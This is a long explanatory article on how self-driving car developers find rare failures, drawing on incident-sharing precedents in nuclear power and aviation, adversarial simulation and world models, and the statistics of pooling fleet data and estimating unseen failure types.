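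Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, and the federal nuclear regulator both investigated. One of the company's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same events at full power could have damaged the core. But neither the company nor the regulator told operators at other plants what to do if the same thing happened there. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where another Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake. This time the leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

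The presidential commission that investigated the accident described this history and urged the industry to analyse its operating experience systematically. In December 1979, the US companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff collect reports of events at member plants, analyse the important ones and send every plant written findings and recommendations. When INPO teams visit a plant, they check whether it has followed the recommendations, a step that ASRS lacks.

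Davis-Besse shows how much a single event can reveal 18 months before a disaster, but it supports pooling less directly than it seems to. The manufacturer and the regulator already had the information and had understood much of it. The failure came later, when somebody needed to turn the diagnosis into instructions for every control room. A shared database of valve failures would not have helped if nobody had written those instructions.

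### What carmakers already pool

Carmakers have adapted the ASIAS model for ordinary cars through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which has brought them together with NHTSA since 2018. MITRE holds the data, as it does for ASIAS. Eleven carmakers take part, including Toyota, Ford, General Motors and Honda, but Tesla, Waymo and Zoox do not. Participation is voluntary, members decide by consensus, and the US Department of Transportation covers the cost, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

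The carmakers in PARTS tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each car has and when it was built and sold, but they don't pool crash recordings. MITRE uses vehicle identification numbers to match this data to police crash reports, which mostly come from NHTSA. Each carmaker receives the combined results and a private comparison of its own cars with the average. NHTSA sees only the combined results, and PARTS publishes figures for a class of vehicle only if at least three carmakers have models in it.

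PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) uses data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It reports that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front. The reduction rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 model years to 52% for 2021–2023. Braking systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. A separate PARTS study, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, reports that cars with automatic braking had up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes in which somebody was hurt.

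PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which the systems may work less well. Suppose half of all cars have automatic braking, and it prevents half of rear-end crashes on dry roads but none on ice. Cars with the system would then cause a third of rear-end crashes on dry roads and half of those on ice. The study found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking made up an unusually large share of crashes involving people aged 15 to 19 on foot, on bicycles or on similar devices.

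A carmaker could use these results to decide where to test, but it would still have to find the cause itself. PARTS doesn't know whether the driver had switched the system on, and warns that the patterns don't prove the system performed badly. The results also come late, since the study appeared in August 2026 and its crash data end in September 2023. Pooling at this scale can reveal a weakness spread across millions of cars, but it is too slow and too coarse to warn a developer about a specific failure that happened last week, such as one involving a fire hose.

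PARTS doesn't cover driverless cars. NHTSA says the partnership may study automated driving systems "one day", and PARTS is considering whether to collect data from cars' own sensors. Its results so far show that competing carmakers will share some safety data through a third party they trust. They share a list of equipment, which reveals far less than a recording of a crash.

### Aircraft are more alike than driving systems

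The usual objection to the aviation precedent is that two airlines with the same model of Boeing have nearly identical machines. If a valve fails on one airline's plane, the other airline has reason to check its own. Waymo's cars and Zoox's have different sensors, software and training data, so one may handle correctly a scene that the other gets wrong. The two reactors in the nuclear example also came from the same manufacturer. Sharing between owners of the same machine is more like what Waymo already does within its own fleet than like sharing between Waymo and Zoox.

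Supporters of pooling can reply that aviation also shares information about hazards across different kinds of aircraft. When ASIAS expanded to smaller operators, it covered more than 50 models, from business jets to piston-engined planes, according to an article published by GAJSC, the general aviation safety committee. A confusing approach procedure or a badly marked taxiway is dangerous to all of them. Goedicke and colleagues similarly argue that a dangerous situation on the road is dangerous whichever company's car encounters it.

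But aircraft of every type have human pilots, who tend to misread ambiguous instructions in similar ways, so crews at different airlines can make the same mistake. Driving systems don't have human pilots in common, so two of them may not misread a hand signal in the same way. The reply is therefore more convincing for hazards that would trouble almost any driver, such as a junction where a wall hides the cross traffic, than for mistakes peculiar to one company's software.

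A developer doesn't have to know in advance which kind it is dealing with. After NHTSA published its file on the Waymo that drove around a school bus in Atlanta, any other developer could put a stopped bus in its simulator to test its own software. Such a test takes a few hours of an engineer's time. If the simulated car drives around the bus, the developer can correct the fault before one of its taxis does the same near children.

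## The view that rare failures must be found before they happen

People who hold the third view argue that real incidents come too late and too rarely to be the main thing developers learn from, regardless of who has the recordings. They want developers to routinely generate dangerous situations, find out which ones the software gets wrong, and correct it before a car meets them on the road. For example, a stopped school bus is easy to foresee, so a developer can put one in its simulator before a taxi drives around a real one.

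Fatal crashes are the extreme case. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would have a fatal crash about every 100 million miles. A fleet that drove four million miles a week would then have one roughly every six months. Its engineers would get two recordings a year, each of a crash that killed at least one person, and the two might show unrelated types of failure.

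### Why ordinary training barely corrects a rare failure

Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, argues that even when the recordings exist, ordinary training makes poor use of them. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic.

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, averaged over all the training examples. If the fallen rider appears in a fraction p of the examples, then

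average loss = (1 − p) × ordinary loss + p × loss on the fallen rider

Suppose the rider appears in one example in a million. The network always fails on that example, so its loss there is 1, and its loss everywhere else is 0.01. The rider then adds 0.000001 to an average loss of about 0.01. Removing the failure entirely would lower the average by the same amount as reducing the loss on ordinary driving by a hundredth of one per cent. In general, a failure in a scene with probability p adds an amount of order p to the average loss, even if the network fails every time the scene occurs.

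The average distance between failures can also hide the problem. If a car comes across a fallen rider once every 50 million miles, software that hits the rider every time still averages 50 million miles between such crashes.

Noise makes matters worse, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Ordinary driving often has several right answers. A driver behind a slow van may overtake or wait, but each recording shows only one choice, so training pushes the network towards overtaking on one example and towards waiting on the next. These pushes cancel out on average, but along the way they disturb whatever the network has learned about the fallen rider. After T training examples, the useful pushes from the rare scene add up to about pT, and the random disturbance adds up to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the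 input. The network learns the scene reliably only if the first is at least as large as the second, which requires roughly

T ≥ 1/(d × p²)

With d at 1,000, the network needs about 100,000 examples to learn a scene that appears once in 10,000 examples, and ten of those show the scene. For a scene that appears once in a million, it needs about a billion examples, including 1,000 that show the scene. So a rarer scene takes longer to turn up, and the network also needs more examples of it.

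Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. They only conjecture that larger networks do worse. Their artificial data also make learning harder than necessary, because the right answer for one rare example doesn't help predict the right answer for another. On the road, software that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist has probably learned something about fallen motorcyclists.

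Their solution is to separate finding failures from fixing them. Instead of reducing the average loss over all driving, they want training to work on whichever scenario currently has the highest loss:

min over θ of max over s of E[loss on variations of s]

Here θ is the network's weights, s is a scenario such as the fallen rider, and E is the average over many variations of that scenario. Averaging within the scenario matters because the single worst example in a large dataset may be a labelling mistake, and training hard on it would do harm.

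Mobileye's tool for finding such scenarios, Meteor, uses AI models that interpret images and text. It starts from the driving software's errors on existing recordings, so no crash has to happen first. In one example, the software seemed to miss people whose legs weren't visible. Meteor turns a possible pattern like this into searches ("feet hidden by car hood") over millions of hours of driving, then checks whether the software also does worse than usual on the scenes it finds. If so, those scenes become training data. When there are too few, a second tool, Genario, generates more.

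Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presented both tools on the day the two essays appeared. Mobileye's leaders wrote the essays, so the argument is also an advertisement. Neither the essays nor the product announcement gives a failure rate before and after Meteor.

The mathematics also gives no reason to prefer generated scenes to real ones. It is an argument against collecting ordinary miles and training on all of them equally, which Tesla's engineers already avoid by using triggers to select clips. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves list searching large fleets for rare events among the methods that help. A developer with 1,000 clips of fallen riders could use each clip many times in training, but it would need a simulator if its own cars, or all developers' cars combined, had recorded only three.

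### Learning only from the dangerous moments

Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity because the events are so rare that most of the available data contain very little information about them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 version of their argument, quantifies the effect on training. During training, a network uses a batch of examples to estimate which change in its weights would improve it. If the ordinary moments contribute nothing to that estimate on average, engineers can leave them out, and the estimate will still be right and much less noisy. If one moment in 10ʳ is dangerous, keeping the ordinary moments makes the variance of the estimate at least 10ʳ times as large, under an assumption that holds best early in training. With one dangerous moment in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

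According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, but the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer failures to learn from. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng argued that the training data must include near misses as well as crashes.

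A year before the 2024 article, Feng and Liu had applied the idea with other researchers, mostly at the University of Michigan. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around a self-driving car rather than the car itself. The surrounding cars normally drove as humans do, but a neural network decided when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The network learned by trial and error from data the team had made "dense" by deleting every moment that wasn't safety-critical, which in one comparison removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to make the car crash, while the one trained on all of them did not.

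Traffic like this is far more dangerous than real traffic, so the team had to correct the crash count. They multiplied each crash by a weight:

weight = probability of these events in real traffic / probability of these events in the test

If a certain cut-in happens on one in a million drives on the road but one in 100 drives in the test, each crash it causes in the test is counted as one ten-thousandth of a crash. With this weighting, the dangerous test traffic gives the same expected crash rate as normal traffic but requires far fewer drives.

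On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives of 400 metres in normal traffic and 91,000 in the dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated cars. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic. From these results, they claim the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

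That 100,000-fold speed-up applies to measuring how often a car crashes, not to training the car, which Feng and colleagues left to later research. They also varied only vehicle movements and the shape of the road, so their tests could not have produced a fire hose or a police officer's hand signal.

### Training the car on generated danger

Later researchers worked on what Feng and colleagues had left undone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that uses a related technique to find failures that nobody had listed beforehand and that can differ between driving systems. *CurricuVLM* (2025) describes a system that uses an AI model that interprets images and text to analyse a driving program's failures, then generates new dangerous scenes to train on. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on simulated near misses as well as crashes improved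 a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how such training works. The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, tested two published driving programs, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test with realistic images. In about 96% of the collisions, the program had detected the other vehicle but still planned a path that hit it. Training on more images of vehicles would have helped little, so the team set out to retrain the planning.

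Seyam and colleagues copied the planning part of each program and supplied it with the positions of road users directly, without camera images. An optimiser then adjusted another vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it into the path the program had planned. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the search kept separate results for different angles and timings. It also looked for an escape path from every attack, and the team discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. They produced realistic video only after this, for 50 scenes per program. The search took around 30 hours on a graphics processor, and they estimate that rendering video for every attempt would have taken 4,300 hours.

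Retraining each program on the 50 scenes generated against it, with the escape path as the right answer, cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Scenes generated against one program helped the other much less. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points after training on SparseDrive's.

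Training on generated scenes doesn't help every program equally. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that it cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but cut the rate of a third program, UniAD, only from 66.7% to 65.2%. (Both this paper and Seyam and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, but SparseDrive's starting rate is much higher here, so the percentages are comparable only within each paper.) UniAD had become much better at predicting the correct path in recorded scenes, but that improvement almost vanished when the program had to drive and its own decisions affected what happened next.

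Training on simulated attacks can also make a car drive far too cautiously. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that this may happen if the attacks become so hard that the car never finds a manoeuvre that works. The difficulty has to match the software's current ability. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software learned more from scene changes aimed at its current weaknesses than from random ones.

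### How a simulator makes a rare event

Developers increasingly generate these scenes with world models, AI systems that simulate an environment and predict what happens next. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving and to its own sensors, so the resulting model generates lidar data as well as camera images.

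Suppose the developer whose taxi drove over a fire hose had such a model. Its engineers could start from the taxi's recording or a typed description of a hose lying across a wet street at night. They could also use a bystander's phone video, because Waymo's model can convert ordinary footage into what a Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. They could then move the hose, make the taxi faster, bring the van behind it closer or turn the rain to snow. In Waymo's model, a typed instruction can change the weather or the time of day.

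Next, the simulated taxi has to drive, and the other road users have to react to it. In a plain replay, the van follows its recorded path whatever the taxi does. If new software brakes for the hose, the van may drive straight through the taxi, which doesn't show the engineers whether braking was safe, because a van that reacted might or might not stop in time. As in Tesla's replays, the simulator also has to fill in views that the real taxi never recorded. Waymo says its model stays realistic even on a completely new route, while methods that reconstruct a scene purely from the recording do not.

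Finally, the developer scores each drive, as Waymo does with its Critic, and retrains the software on the ones that went badly. The repeat test should include some scenes the software didn't train on.

World models can also reproduce failures of recognition that basic simulators miss, such as the hose mistaken for paint, because they generate an image that the software has to interpret. But the test is reliable only if the image is realistic. If the generated hose is a little too round or too bright, the software may recognise it in the simulator and still miss a real one.

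### What a simulator leaves out

Genie 3's training on general video lets Waymo simulate things its own cars have never encountered. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. But someone still has to decide what to simulate, and Kannan (2026) writes in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that thinking up every rare case is impossible because there are far too many. Kannan's company, Motional, instead selected 20,000 unusual clips, totaling 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving, and is releasing them to other researchers.

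An automatic search can find dangerous cases that nobody has thought of, but only within the limits its designers set. Seyam and colleagues never specified cut-ins or head-on approaches, but their search found both kinds of attack. Because the search controlled a vehicle's steering and acceleration, every danger it found came from a vehicle.

Being able to generate a scene doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it. Waymo's February announcement showed a generated scene of a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it, but by April its cars were having trouble with real flooded roads. Waymo may not yet have tested its driving software in simulated floods, or the simulated floods may have been too easy, and the public record doesn't show which.

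The second possibility worries critics most. Simulated drivers who always brake in time could teach a car that sudden stops are safe. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can mislead developers by making a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, objects above all to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise asked where the "ground truth" is when "you have AI talking to AI."

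In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers retrained a driving program inside their world model and reported fewer collisions, but they measured the improvement in simulation too. They kept the test scenes separate from the training scenes, which guards against memorising but not against an error in how simulated traffic behaves, because the same error could be present in both sets.

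Waabi, another self-driving company, has tried to measure realism directly by comparing how its software drives in simulation and in the real world. It reports a realism score of 99.7%. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that developers should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated tests. Waymo says its own model is the most realistic so far, but bases this claim on internal benchmarks.

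Waabi calculated its score with its own method, and a high overall score can hide rare errors, just as a low average loss can. A simulator could match real driving almost perfectly in ordinary traffic but be wrong about every fallen motorcyclist, and its score would hardly change. The comparison also needs a real drive for each simulated one. Engineers can use a dummy on a test track in place of the rider, but the rarer and more dangerous the scene, the less likely they are to have a real drive to compare it with.

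Waymo responded to the critics by citing its results on the road. It says that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have been. This is good evidence that Waymo's development process as a whole, of which simulation is a large part, produces safe driving. But the results can't show how much of the safety comes from simulation, or how the cars will cope with a danger they haven't encountered yet.

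### One incident, thousands of variants

Few developers propose to do without real incidents. Mobileye says it aims to extend real driving data where reality can't supply enough examples quickly, and Genario starts from failures that Meteor has found in recordings. Engineers can turn one clip of a fire hose into 2,400 scenes by combining ten positions of the hose, eight speeds, six kinds of weather and five distances to the van behind, although choosing the variants that matter is difficult. The clip also confirms that the situation occurs and that their software fails in it, which no simulator can do. It gives them a real image of a hose to check the generated ones against.

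Simulation therefore reduces the number of clips a developer needs from its competitors. Without a simulator, it might need hundreds to retrain its software, but with a good one, the first clip is very useful and later ones add little. The clip may not have to come from similar sensors. If Waymo's conversion of ordinary video works as well as the company says, its engineers could convert a few seconds of video from a rival's front camera into Waymo camera and lidar data and test whether their own cars would have driven over the hose.

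## How much sooner a larger pool sees a rare failure

A good simulator can turn one clip of a fire hose into thousands of tests, but a car has to record that clip first. How long that takes depends on how rare the failure is and how far the fleet drives, so the time a developer saves by pooling data can range from days to years.

### The wait for the first case

Suppose a failure type occurs at an average rate of r per mile and a fleet drives M miles a week. The chance of getting through one mile without the failure is 1 − r. Over t weeks the fleet drives Mt miles, and its chance of getting through all of them is 1 − r multiplied by itself Mt times. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly exp(−rMt), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Therefore:

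chance of a first case within t weeks = 1 − exp(−rMt)

mean wait for the first case = 1/(rM) weeks

The second formula is more intuitive. If a fleet averages 0.1 cases a week, it waits ten weeks, on average, for a case.

If a failure occurs once per 50 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week, like Waymo's in late 2025, would have one after 25 weeks on average. A hypothetical competitor that drives 40,000 miles a week would have one after an average of 1,250 weeks, or 24 years. If the two companies pool their records, and each company's failures are informative to the other, both would learn of one after about 24.5 weeks on average.

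| | Miles a week | Mean wait | Chance of a first case within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet alone | 40,000 | 1,250 weeks | 4.1% |
| Large fleet alone | 2,000,000 | 25 weeks | 87.5% |
| Both together | 2,040,000 | 24.5 weeks | 88.0% |

The wait varies widely around the mean. The failure has a 50% chance of appearing in the large fleet within about 17 weeks, but a 5% chance of not appearing for at least 75 weeks.

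Pooling cuts the small developer's wait by 98% and the large developer's by 2%, which is half a week on average. The small fleet drives one mile in every 51, so it has the failure first one time in 51. The large developer saves time only in those cases, but it then saves 25 weeks on average, because the time it has already waited doesn't bring its own first case any nearer.

A large developer can gain much more from its own growth than from pooling with a small one. Waymo doubled its weekly mileage within six months, which would cut the wait in this example to 12.5 weeks. A fleet driving two million miles a week would need 50 partners the size of the small one to gain as much by pooling. Ten small developers pooling without the large one would still wait 125 weeks. Pooling shortens every member's wait substantially only when the members are equal in size. Two such developers would each halve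 their wait.

These calculations assume that a failure is equally likely on every mile, which favours the large fleet, but many failures depend on the place. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. If a failure occurs once per 50 million miles in every city, Waymo's cars have almost certainly encountered it by now. If it occurs at that rate only in Phoenix, the chance that they have encountered it is 84%. If it occurs at that rate only in Atlanta, the chance is 16%. A competitor with 20 million miles in Atlanta would have a 33% chance of having encountered the Atlanta failure, even if its whole fleet were a tenth the size of Waymo's.

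Someone also has to notice a first case before anyone can learn from it. If a developer notices only one case in four, the effective rate is r/4, and the large fleet's mean wait rises from 25 weeks to 100. A failure that nobody noticed may still have happened, as NHTSA reasoned in the school-bus case. A failure that occurs on average once per 50 million miles has an 86% chance of happening at least once in 100 million miles.

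### When only some failures carry over

The pooled figure of 24.5 weeks assumes that the two developers' cars fail in the same ways. If only a share s of the other developer's failures also applies to one's own system, then

useful exposure = own miles + s × the other developer's miles

With s at 0.1, the small developer has a useful exposure of 240,000 miles a week and waits 208 weeks, or four years, instead of six months. This is still a sixth of the time it would wait alone. The large developer now saves about eight hours.

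The formula gives each of the other developer's incidents its own chance s of being useful. If s applies to whole failure types instead, the average wait is much longer. Suppose the small developer's software shares a tenth of its failure types with the large developer's. The wait falls to 24.5 weeks for the shared types and stays at 1,250 for the rest, an average of about 1,127. A small developer should therefore expect pooling to remove some of its blind spots very quickly and leave the others unchanged. Experiments are needed to measure s between real developers. In one such experiment, scenes generated against SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive about a third as much as scenes generated against DiffusionDrive itself.

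Pooling shortens the wait but doesn't diagnose or repair the failure. Waymo took 26 weeks from the crash at the hand-directed intersection to the end of its software update. If every repair took that long, the large developer in the example would need an average of 51 weeks from the start of the wait to a corrected fleet without pooling, and 50.5 with it. Finishing repairs one week sooner would save it twice as much time as pooling. For the small developer, pooling would cut the total from 1,276 weeks to 50.5, and repair would take up more than half of the remaining time.

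Delays in sharing reduce the large developer's gain further. If the small developer shares its record only after completing its own 26-week repair, there is a 65% chance that the large fleet will already have encountered the failure.

The first case comes after 50 million miles of driving on average, however many cars share those miles, so a larger pool sees it in fewer weeks but not fewer miles. Covering the miles in less time doesn't make pedestrians safer. During a 26-week repair, a fleet that drives two million miles a week has about one more case, and a fleet that drives four million has about two. Slow repairs are therefore more dangerous when a fleet grows quickly. Pooling benefits the public because the second developer can learn of the failure without a first crash of its own.

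### What remains after the common failures have gone

A developer's software contains many types of failure at once, some common and some extremely rare, and pooling crash data changes how quickly the developer discovers them.

Consider what happens after a fleet has driven T miles. A failure type with rate r has still not occurred with probability exp(−rT). If it has occurred, assume that the developer fixed it. On average, the type then contributes r × exp(−rT) to future failures, and the sum over all types is the residual failure rate, meaning the rate of failures from causes that nobody has yet found and fixed:

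residual failure rate = r₁exp(−r₁T) + r₂exp(−r₂T) + r₃exp(−r₃T) + …

This sum looks useless, because nobody knows the rates. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that it has an upper limit anyway. A common failure type contributes little because the developer has almost certainly found it. A very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever happens. The largest contribution comes from somewhere in between, and calculus gives the exact place, r = 1/T. A type with that rate contributes 1/(eT), so N types together can't contribute more than

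N/(eT)

After 100 million miles, for example, a failure type with a rate of one per 10 million miles contributes almost nothing. One with a rate of one per billion miles contributes a failure every 1.1 billion miles. A type with a rate of one per 100 million miles contributes the most, a failure every 272 million miles. If the software started with 1,000 failure types, the residual rate is therefore at most one failure per 272,000 miles. After 200 million miles, that maximum falls to one per 544,000 miles.

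Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with records from real software. In an experiment with three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults among them, the software mostly ran at least as long between failures as the limit predicts. The worst exception was a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. In telephone switching equipment, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the prediction. It dropped again late in the equipment's life, apparently because the supplier was installing switches at new sites that used the software differently. Similarly, when a robotaxi company opens in another city, T starts from zero for any failure peculiar to that city, however many miles the company has driven elsewhere.

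The limit also holds only if the developer corrects each failure type the first time it occurs. If engineers need d incidents to work out the cause, the limit rises to Nd/(eT). A developer that needs four incidents therefore has to drive four times as far to reach the same limit as one that needs a single incident. Halving the number of incidents needed lowers the limit as much as doubling the pool, and is probably easier for a large developer with few partners of its own size.

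### If the tail is heavy

N/(eT) does not help if the long tail is so heavy that the number of failure types has no practical limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that a heavy tail may leave substantial risk after deployment, and notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires companies to keep using feedback from the field.

The following illustration shows what more exposure achieves in such a case. Suppose the number of failure types with a rate close to r is proportional to r^−(1+a), where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, there are ten times as many types above any given rate as there are above a rate 100 times higher. The sum over types becomes an integral, which Bishop and Bloomfield also use:

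residual failure rate = c ∫ r × r^−(1+a) × exp(−rT) dr = c ∫ r^−a × exp(−rT) dr

Here c sets the overall number of types. Writing u for rT moves T outside the integral:

residual failure rate = c × T^−(1−a) × ∫ u^−a × exp(−u) du

Once the fleet has driven far enough to find the most common failure types, the remaining integral is nearly constant, and the residual rate falls only as T^(−(1−a)). Halving the rate then takes four times the exposure if a = 0.5 and 32 times if a = 0.8.

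The value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy and doesn't come from crash data. The illustration also assumes that developers eliminate every failure type at its first occurrence and never create a new one with an update, which is better than real developers do. The true distribution may be more favorable, though. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that software faults have log-normal failure rates. Those rates also span a wide range, but the number of faults is finite, so a fleet that drove far enough would start to run out of them.

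If a = 0.5 and everything again carries over between the two invented developers, whose mileages are in the ratio 50 to 1, pooling lowers the large developer's residual rate by 1% and the small developer's by 86%. Two equal developers would each double their exposure but lower their residual rates by only 29%.

Software testers have run into the same problem in fuzzing, where a machine feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. Böhme and Falk tested almost 300 open-source programs in *Fuzzing* and found that testers with twice the machines can find all the known bugs in half the time, but might need to double the machines again for every additional new bug they want to find within 24 hours. Most of the failures ahead of a small driving developer are ones that a large competitor has already met, so a pool speeds it up the way extra machines speed up the search for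 known bugs. The large developer has already found those failures and is looking for new ones, each of which might require doubling the pool again to find in the same time.

### How many future incidents will be new

A developer can get a rough idea of what it has yet to find from its own incident log. The obvious way is to count how often each failure type has occurred and assume that future incidents will divide up in the same proportions. But these shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for types that haven't occurred yet. Statisticians call the share that belongs to them the missing probability mass, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. The standard estimate of it, published by I. J. Good in 1953 and now known as Good–Turing, is very simple:

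share of future incidents that will be of unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of incidents

Suppose a log contains 400 incidents, and 40 of them are each the only example of their failure type. If one incident is removed at random, there is a 10% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 399. The next incident is in roughly the same position, so it has about a 10% chance of being a type that isn't in the log.

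The same count can show how useful another developer's log is. Suppose a small developer has recorded ten incidents, eight of them of types it has seen only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, 80% of its future incidents will be of types it has not seen. If it then finds five of those eight types in a large developer's log, three of its ten incidents would still have been new even with both logs, so the estimate falls to 30%. If none of the eight had matched, the large developer's log would have been no use to it, however long it was. Ten incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, but the comparison requires only a list of failure types from each developer, not recordings.

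A developer who checks the estimate every week and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough may stop in a week when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. The researchers tried it on records of about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. They used an AI model to look for failures in the sessions and grouped the failures into 538 types. They then drew sessions at random and calculated the chance that the next one would contain a failure of an unseen type.

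The chance that the next session would contain a new type of incident started at about 15% and was still not far below 10% after thousands of sessions. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance had fallen below 10%. Coding agents differ from cars, but this real incident log shows a long tail, in which the developer keeps finding new types and the chance of finding another falls slowly.

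Li and colleagues point out that the estimate of what remains depends on what counts as unseen. The estimate will be high if a hose and a cable are two failure types because they look different, and low if every object that the software overlooks belongs to one type, in which case the developer may believe it has finished. The most useful rule is to count a failure as seen only if the existing fixes would have prevented it. Developers who compare logs would also need to use the same rule, or the comparison would measure differences in how they classify failures.

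The estimate doesn't account for severity either. An unseen type that makes up one incident in 1,000 might involve anything from a scraped bumper to a child's death. Another weakness is that the software may need more than one example to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations for which a machine-learning system has some examples, but fewer than it needs to be reliable.

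### How many miles show that a fix worked

After a repair, the developer has to wait to see whether the failure recurs. If the repair had no effect and the failure still occurred at its old rate r, the chance of its cars driving n miles without another case would be exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. This is the basis of the statistical rule of three, which says that after n miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

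For a failure that used to occur once per 50 million miles, the developer needs 150 million miles without a recurrence to show that the rate has fallen at all. The large fleet drives that far in 75 weeks, three times as long as the first case took to appear. The small fleet needs 72 years. Showing that the fix has removed nine-tenths of the failures takes either fleet ten times as long. If the fix has failed completely, the failure will recur in the large fleet after 25 weeks on average.

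Pooling barely helps at this stage. The other developer's cars run different software, so their miles without the failure aren't evidence that this fix works. A developer's own miles may not count either if it has changed the software since. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test driving supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. Under that rule, a fleet that gets a new version every two months would never complete a 75-week test.

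Developers need fewer miles if they have other reasons to trust the new version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues devised a cautious way to use an old system's failure history as evidence about its replacement. This helps only as far as the developer can show that the replacement is no worse, which would be false if it had a regression.

The best-known calculation about self-driving cars is the rule of three applied to deaths. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show with confidence C that its cars complete any given mile safely with probability R. The answer is

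n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With C at 95%, the top of the fraction is −3.0, and for a small failure rate r, the bottom is almost exactly −r, which gives 3/r again. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that is about twelve and a half years. Google's whole test programme, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

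Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Ten years later, Waymo has driven the 275 million miles their test requires, though with paying passengers. At 3.9 million miles a week, it must have passed that total in early July 2026. The distance alone doesn't pass the test, which applies to a single version of the software and allows no deaths. Kalra and Paddock expected a few million miles to be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are far more common than deaths, and Waymo has plenty of evidence on these. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, which implies three such crashes instead of about 58.

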